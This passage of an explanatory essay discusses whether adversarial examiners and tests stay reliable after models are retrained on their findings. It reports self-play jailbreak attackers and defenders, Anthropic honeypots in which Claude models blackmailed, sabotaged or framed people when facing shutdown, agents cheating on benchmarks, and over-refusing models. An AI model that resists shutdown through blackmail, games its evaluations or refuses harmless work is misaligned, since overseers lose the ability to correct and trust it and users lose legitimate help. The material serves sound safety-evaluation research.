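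The search of the merged model was more valuable, because it dealt with a problem that the earlier training had made worse. Small models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase and never finish their answer. On 395 requests for long answers, this happened 4 times with the model Hashmi and colleagues started from, 17 times with the merged model, and once after training on examples taken from the merged model. The benchmarks couldn't reveal the problem, since their answers are only a few words long. Failures collected before the merger would have been a poor guide to it, because it had grown since then. The evidence is weaker for a second, faster version of the student, where the counts were 4, 6 and 2, differences that could easily be due to chance.

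Earlier in the process, training the student only on new material raised its score for following instructions from 51.5 to 58.8, but lowered its scores in the other three areas by 5 to 10 points. With old material mixed in and separate learning rates for different parts of the model, the instruction-following score rose to 65.3 and the other scores stayed within a point of where they started.

These gains were measured on fixed tests that the teacher didn't write, so they extend beyond the teacher's own questions. They don't show how many failures the teacher would find if it searched the final model for as long as it searched the earlier one. Hashmi and colleagues also point out that the catalogue can't include weaknesses the teacher can't recognise.

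### Training the examiner and the model together

The examiner and the examined model can also learn at the same time instead of taking turns. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to language models that should refuse harmful requests. A single model plays both the attacker, which rewrites a request to get past the safeguards, and the defender, which responds to it. A separate model judges whether the response is safe, and reinforcement learning then improves the model in both roles.

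The examiner benefits from training against a defender that keeps learning. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker that trained against a fixed defender and tended to settle on a few similar attacks. Jain and colleagues' questioner had the same tendency and needed special reward terms to overcome it. A defender that learns can have a similar effect to those terms, because an attack stops earning reward once the defender can handle it.

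The defender was substantially more robust on 14 safety benchmarks than a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks. This is better evidence than a falling success rate for its training partner, which might only mean that the partner had become worse at attacking. But the Go programs also did well against existing adversaries, so a harder test is to train a new attacker against the defender's final weights. Sharing one set of weights between attacker and defender could also be a limitation, since the attacker may have trouble finding a weakness that comes from something neither role has learned.

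In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attacking and defending agents take turns rewriting programs instead of adjusting weights. The defender tries to get a humanoid robot to its goal while the attacker interferes with the robot's sensors and commands. As in Go, defenses fixed particular failures, but later attacks got around them. For example, after the defender limited how fast the robot's reported progress could increase, a new attack falsified the reports slowly enough to stay under the limit.

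The robot always reached its goal when there was no attack, with or without a defense. Without a defense, 30 of 40 attacks stopped it. The researchers then did 120 runs of the attacks against defenses from the same process. In the 90 runs with attacks that had stopped the undefended robot, it reached the goal 11 times. The other 30 runs used attacks that had been harmless without a defense, but the robot failed in 16. Some of those failures may be chance variation between runs, but they suggest that the defenses sometimes stopped the robot by reacting to a harmless attack.

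## Can the examiner still judge a model trained on its findings?

After retraining, the same examiner can search the model again, and any failure it finds is as real as before. But a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the model has few failures than it was before retraining, because the model may only have learned to do well on the kinds of cases this examiner tries. The Go programs, for example, learned to beat every earlier adversary and then lost to new ones.

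A developer can avoid this problem by never training on the failures and using the examiner only to decide which models to keep. This approach has drawbacks, and whether they are worth accepting depends on how often retraining really repairs a model.

### Discarding models or retraining them

Here, a "sound" model is one with no serious weakness of the kind the examiner looks for. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models with different recipes, and only 10% of them are sound. The examiner correctly judges 90% of the sound models and 90% of the unsound ones. It fails a few sound models because of wrong labels, and passes some unsound ones because its search misses their failures.

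| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 90 |
| Fail | 10 | 810 |

If the developer discards every model that fails, 180 remain and half of them are sound. If the developer instead retrains the failing models until they pass, and they learn only how to pass, all 1,000 pass but only 10% are sound, the same share as with no examiner.

That worst case is plausible when a small change to the weights can make an unsound model pass while leaving it unsound. Training makes many small changes, each in a direction that improves the result, so it will probably reach that change before it reaches a real repair. Discarding models that fail doesn't change any model's weights, so the examiner's 90% accuracy, which was measured on models that nobody had adjusted to the test, still holds for the ones that remain.

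Most retraining presumably falls somewhere in between. Suppose it truly repairs a share $r$ of the 810 unsound models that fail, while the rest only learn to pass. If it doesn't damage any sound models, then

$$\text{share of sound models} = \frac{100 + 810r}{1000} = 0.10 + 0.81r$$

This reaches 50% when $r$ is about 0.49. Retraining therefore beats discarding if it repairs more than about half of the failing unsound models.

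The dispute is then about $r$, which is a share of whole models. The examiner used for training can't measure it, because all the retrained models pass. The repair rate is a different quantity, measured on individual inputs, and Qi and Wang's model had a high one even when it had become worse overall.

The break-even point also depends on how good the examiner is. Suppose only 1% of models are sound, and the examiner passes 90% of the sound models and 45% of the rest. Discarding the models that fail then raises the share of sound models from 1% to just 2%, and retraining can match that by repairing about 2% of the unsound models that fail. A developer with such a weak examiner loses little by training on its findings, but has little reason to trust the resulting model.

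### When discarding works less well

In the example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that does. That may be acceptable for a small image classifier, but hardly for a language model that takes months to train. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, an essay on tests of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, points out that organisations can discard only a limited number of models. A developer who can train only one model has an 82% chance of getting one that fails. For that developer, the chance that the first model is sound matters more than the quality of the test.

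The essay's more fundamental objection is that training recipes are not independent, because most of them come from the same people, using the same ideas and data. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the general approach is good and half of the recipes produce sound models, and a four in five chance that it is bad and none do. The overall share of sound models is still 10%, and if the first model passes, it is still 50% likely to be sound. But if the first five models fail, the approach is probably bad, and a sixth model that passes is only about 6% likely to be sound.

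Training on the test can also help more than it hurts. The essay makes this point with Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}$$

The first factor on the right measures how informative the test is, and the second is the odds that a model is sound before anyone tests it. In the original example they are 9 and 1/9, which gives even odds. Suppose that training on the test lowers the first factor to 3 but raises the share of sound models to 30%. The odds are then 3 × 3/7, or 9 to 7, so a model that passes is 56% likely to be sound, slightly better than the even odds from discarding.

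The opposite can also happen. In one of the essay's examples, a model scores well on a test by confessing few mistakes. A basically honest model with some small flaws might confess more than a dishonest one, so training for a good score could favour dishonesty. The essay doesn't defend a general rule in either direction, and the formula alone can't provide one because it depends on numbers that nobody has measured for most tests.

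### Choosing by the same test for ten years

Developers can overfit to a test without ever training on it, because they look at the latest results, try something similar to what worked, and keep the best of many attempts. Suppose 150 versions of a model are equally good and would each get half of all possible questions right. If their mistakes were independent, the luckiest version would score about 59% on a test of 200 questions.

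Image classification is a good historical test of how much this matters. By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade, and had often tuned their models directly on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new classifiers on both the original and new test sets.

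| Images | Classifier | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the original test | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

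Every classifier did worse on the new images, but the most recent ones lost the least. They should have lost the most if the drop came from years of tuning to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the classifiers' ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, the classifiers got almost exactly their original ImageNet scores. So the old tests were still good for choosing between classifiers, although the classifiers didn't get the same scores even on images collected in nearly the same way.

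*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a likely reason why reuse did so little harm. If classifiers tend to get the same images wrong, a lucky choice of test images raises all their scores by about the same amount, so luck has less effect on which one scores highest. The 59% in the example above would be lower for the same reason.

This is decent evidence that choosing between models by a test does much less damage than the worst case for retraining would suggest. But it comes from large, fixed tests on which researchers mostly compared average scores. An examiner returns the inputs on which a model did worst, and a developer who studies those can adapt to them far more precisely than to an average score. The researchers also weren't training their classifiers on the test images, so the result isn't evidence that a test remains reliable after a model is trained on it.

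### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic has published a case in which training of this kind made a test misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop the company's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail the engineer. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

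Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three honeypots, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. To fix this, Kutasov and colleagues first tried training the model on tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, written by Claude, with answers in which the model didn't misbehave.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
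|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get the answers with ethical reasoning, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote, such as to be open and respect established rules, then removed those instructions before training. In the last row, a user faces the dilemma instead of the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks the model for advice. The model gives a thoughtful answer.

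Apart from the difference in size, the last two training sets are equally good as measured by the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. They conclude that training on cases like the test is risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

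A developer who had only the honeypots would have seen the rate fall from 22% to 1% and probably concluded that the problem was solved. These results are hard to convert into a value of $r$ because they come from a few models rather than hundreds, but the two kinds of training data clearly differ in how much they repair.

Training on data unlike the test wasn't enough. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate in the honeypots was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. What the model learned from the advice depended heavily on the quality of the answers.

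Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker because the two models also differ in size and in much of the rest of their training.

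Kutasov and colleagues used the honeypots to compare many versions of their training sets, which is a form of selection, so the honeypots were not a completely fresh test of the advice data either. The audit is therefore better evidence, though they acknowledge that it covers a finite set of scenarios and can't rule out harm in others.

### Optimising against several tests at once

A later experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents ten kinds of failure to try to correct, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. For each kind, five agents proposed ways to train a small open language model. Each method was given about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents then saw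 the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

The agents never saw the test questions. A monitoring program read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

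The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for $n$ benchmarks is the $n$th root of their product. A method with shares of 60%, 60% and 0% on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0%. The agents therefore couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another.

For all ten failures, the method with the highest overall score also beat the untrained model on another benchmark, which was hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the ones they chose. They tested those with Petri, the automated auditing program that holds conversations in scenarios it generates. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, and the gains largely carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

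The result depended on having several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (hiding instructions in text a model has to process), the best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method achieved 2% and −12%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, using three teams that each worked on a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but their best methods made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. Some of the rejected methods relied on making the model refuse nearly everything. One of the resulting models complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

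Even with several benchmarks, a better score didn't always mean a better model. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods with different rankings. The table gives Petri's scores, from 1 to 10, where higher is worse.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
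| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| At or near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already had nearly all of the benefit. The agents' further progress on the benchmarks improved the audit results little or not at all, as one would expect if the agents had begun to exploit the benchmarks' peculiarities. But Chen and colleagues point out that such small models may have reached the limit of what they could learn, or that the gains may have continued too slowly to detect. Four methods for each failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

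All ten chosen methods also made the model worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check for lost abilities could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### Why one test misled and the others did not

The number and variety of the tests is the best-supported explanation. Chen and colleagues varied the number of benchmarks and changed little else. With only one benchmark, they got a large improvement on that test and almost none elsewhere, much as Kutasov and colleagues did. Kutasov and colleagues used three honeypots, but all three were similar dilemmas, so they may have worked more like a single test.

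The training data also differed. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately wrote training cases that resembled the honeypots, but Chen and colleagues prohibited this, so their agents had only the scores to guide them. Chen and colleagues' experiment is therefore partly a case of selection, between discarding failed models and training on the failures an examiner finds. It doesn't show that retraining on those failures would have worked as well.

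The two experiments also had different standards for success. Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same underlying problem in new situations. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems, and don't expect a fix for one to help with the other. The audit in the Anthropic experiment covered a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas might have looked better on a new set of dilemmas, and some of the agents' methods might have looked worse in a broad audit, but nobody seems to have tried either test.

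An image classifier trained on lamps seen from below can likewise be tested on chairs seen from below and on lamps in glaring light. If it did better on the chairs, the training would have repaired a limited weakness, but that would be no reason to expect it to do better in glaring light.

Chen and colleagues also report an experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model. This time the agent optimised directly for Petri's scores on all ten failures. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it reached 65% on the alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri's scores were now the target, Petri could no longer serve as an independent test, as it had for the small models.

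### What to train on and what to hold back

The strictest position is never to train on an examiner's findings. This keeps the examiner's verdicts informative, as in the calculation with discarded models, but developers may end up using a model with a weakness they know about and could have reduced. The position is also harder to follow than it looks. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. It warns that a company can easily put training pressure by accident on something it meant to hold out, and that its evaluations can then be badly misleading.

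At the other extreme, some researchers would train against every test, provided that the tests are strong and varied. If each test misses different things, a model would need a separate trick for each to pass them all without improving, and real improvement may be easier to learn. The experiments with one benchmark and with several give this idea some support. However, a developer who has trained against every test has none left to check whether the model really improved.

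Most proposals are to train on some findings and hold out others. The earlier example shows how much a second examiner can add. Suppose the developer retrains the failing models on the first examiner's findings, and this repairs only 20% of the unsound ones. All 1,000 models now pass the first examiner's test, and 262 of them are sound. A second examiner, also right 90% of the time and unaffected by the training, then tests all of them.

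| What the developer does | Models left | Sound models left | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the first examiner's findings | 1,000 | 262 | 26% |
| Retrain, then discard what the second examiner fails | 310 | 236 | 76% |
| Discard what either examiner fails, with no retraining | 90 | 81 | 90% |

Retraining models and then examining them again leaves almost three times as many sound models as discarding alone, but a model that passes is less likely to be sound. A developer with a small budget might reasonably prefer the second row, while one who can't tolerate a mistake might prefer the third.

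These figures assume that the examiners make independent mistakes. If the second examiner misses exactly the same failures as the first, the retrained models will pass it too and the share stays at 26%. Training a model to pass one test can also make a held-out test less informative, even if nobody trains on the held-out test. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* therefore advises developers to find out how closely their training and evaluation tests are related, and to be cautious about training against a test that resembles one they rely on for evaluation.

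### Setting up a second examiner

A second examiner needs to differ from the first in more than its search method. Shu and colleagues' two examiners search in very different ways, but they share a rendering program, a list of adjustable settings and a source of labels. Neither could find a failure that depends on something the program can't draw, and a wrong label would cause errors in both. Liu and colleagues tested their retrained pose estimators on photographs of dancers, which were a better check than another search with the same simulator because they came from a different source.

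The held-out failures should differ in kind from those used for training, as in a diagnosis by fine-tuning. If an examiner finds 1,000 views of lamps from below that the model gets wrong, and a developer trains on 900 of them, the other 100 are near-copies of the training data.

The results also need protection from cheating. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block the agents from reading the hidden benchmark, instead of trusting them not to look. This was sensible, since they found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they reviewed. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its ranking, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

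Resubmitting the same method is an extreme case of overusing a test. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* describes a technique by Dwork and colleagues that limits the damage by adding noise to the reported scores, which allows many more uses of the same test in the worst case. It also cites Blum and Hardt, who showed that a test stays reliable for more uses if developers only find out whether they have beaten the previous best. An examiner could similarly report only whether a model passed and keep the failures secret, but the developer would then learn little about what to fix.

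A simpler rule is to use one held-out test to choose between models and a second, used only once, for the final evaluation. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark and Petri this way in their main experiment.

### Changing the recipe

A developer can also learn from the failures without training on them. If an examiner finds that a classifier fails on lamps seen from below, the developer might check the training data, find few pictures of any object from below, and collect more for all kinds of objects. The new classifier isn't trained on the examiner's pictures, so they remain a useful test, at least the first few times the developer does this.

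Kutasov and colleagues' standard process is to look for the cause of a failure, test their explanation, and then look for a remedy that also works on a held-out evaluation. They concluded that Claude had misbehaved in the honeypots mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and included no examples of the model using tools to act. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing training tasks brought a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools for those tasks.

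*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends something similar for developers who can make several attempts. They should use their best tests on models they plan to discard, to learn which training ideas are bad, and save the good ideas for the final model. According to the essay, this is better than drawing training recipes at random until one passes. It also works better when recipes share a flaw, because the developer responds to repeated failures by changing the approach instead of just trying again.

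The drawbacks are that the developer must train the model again and must diagnose the failures correctly. If the classifier's design causes the failures, more views from below won't help much. Each time the developer changes the training recipe and checks it against the same failures, the recipe becomes a little more adapted to them. Experience with ImageNet suggests that this happens slowly, but a failure set is usually much smaller than ImageNet.

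### Leaving the weights alone

The third option is to leave the model as it is and use the failures to recognise danger during operation. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, tried this with recordings of accidents instead of an examiner's findings. A vision-language model explained what had gone wrong in each recording, and a language model sorted the explanations into failure modes, such as driving too close to the car in front. They then gave the same language model the list and tested whether it could warn of accidents in new recordings before they happened.

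The table compares the F1 scores of this monitor, the same monitor without the list, and a classifier trained on labelled recordings. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of warnings that were right and the share of dangerous cases that got a warning.

| Monitor | Driving | Driving, another collection | Indoor robot | Indoor robot, another building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the list of failure modes | 71.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
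| Without the list | 54.1% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 40.5% |
| Trained classifier | 65.3% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 22.4% |

The list helped in all four cases. The trained classifiers were about as good on familiar material but much worse on unfamiliar material, so describing a failure mode seems to generalize better than training on examples of it. On the first set of driving videos, the monitor warned an average of 0.61 seconds ahead with the list and 0.47 seconds without it. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 8 metres in 0.61 seconds, which might be enough time for automatic braking to reduce an impact but is too little for most drivers to react.

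For the robot, Gupta and colleagues connected the monitor to a simpler, more cautious navigation program that took over when the monitor gave a warning. In the case they show, the robot's usual program mistakes a glass door for an opening, and the cautious program steers the robot away.

They also retrained the navigation program on 40,000 additional examples from places like those where the robot had failed, such as near blank walls and thin objects. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, while the same number of examples from everywhere lowered it only to 34%. They don't report a failure rate for the robot with the monitor and fallback, so it's unclear whether those or retraining made it safer.

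If a developer leaves the weights alone, earlier examinations of the model remain valid. Retraining can break things that used to work, so the developer has to test them all again. A monitor can also do harm by stopping the robot when nothing is wrong, but the developer can adjust it or switch it off without changing the model. However, the model still has the weakness, and every failure the monitor misses will have the same consequences as before.

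The monitor also needs its own held-out examination, because the accidents used to compile its list of failure modes are no longer a fair test of it. Gupta and colleagues tested it on other recordings, including some from a second collection of crashes and some from a different building. In the new building, its F1 score was 50%, so it still missed many collisions, gave many false alarms, or both.
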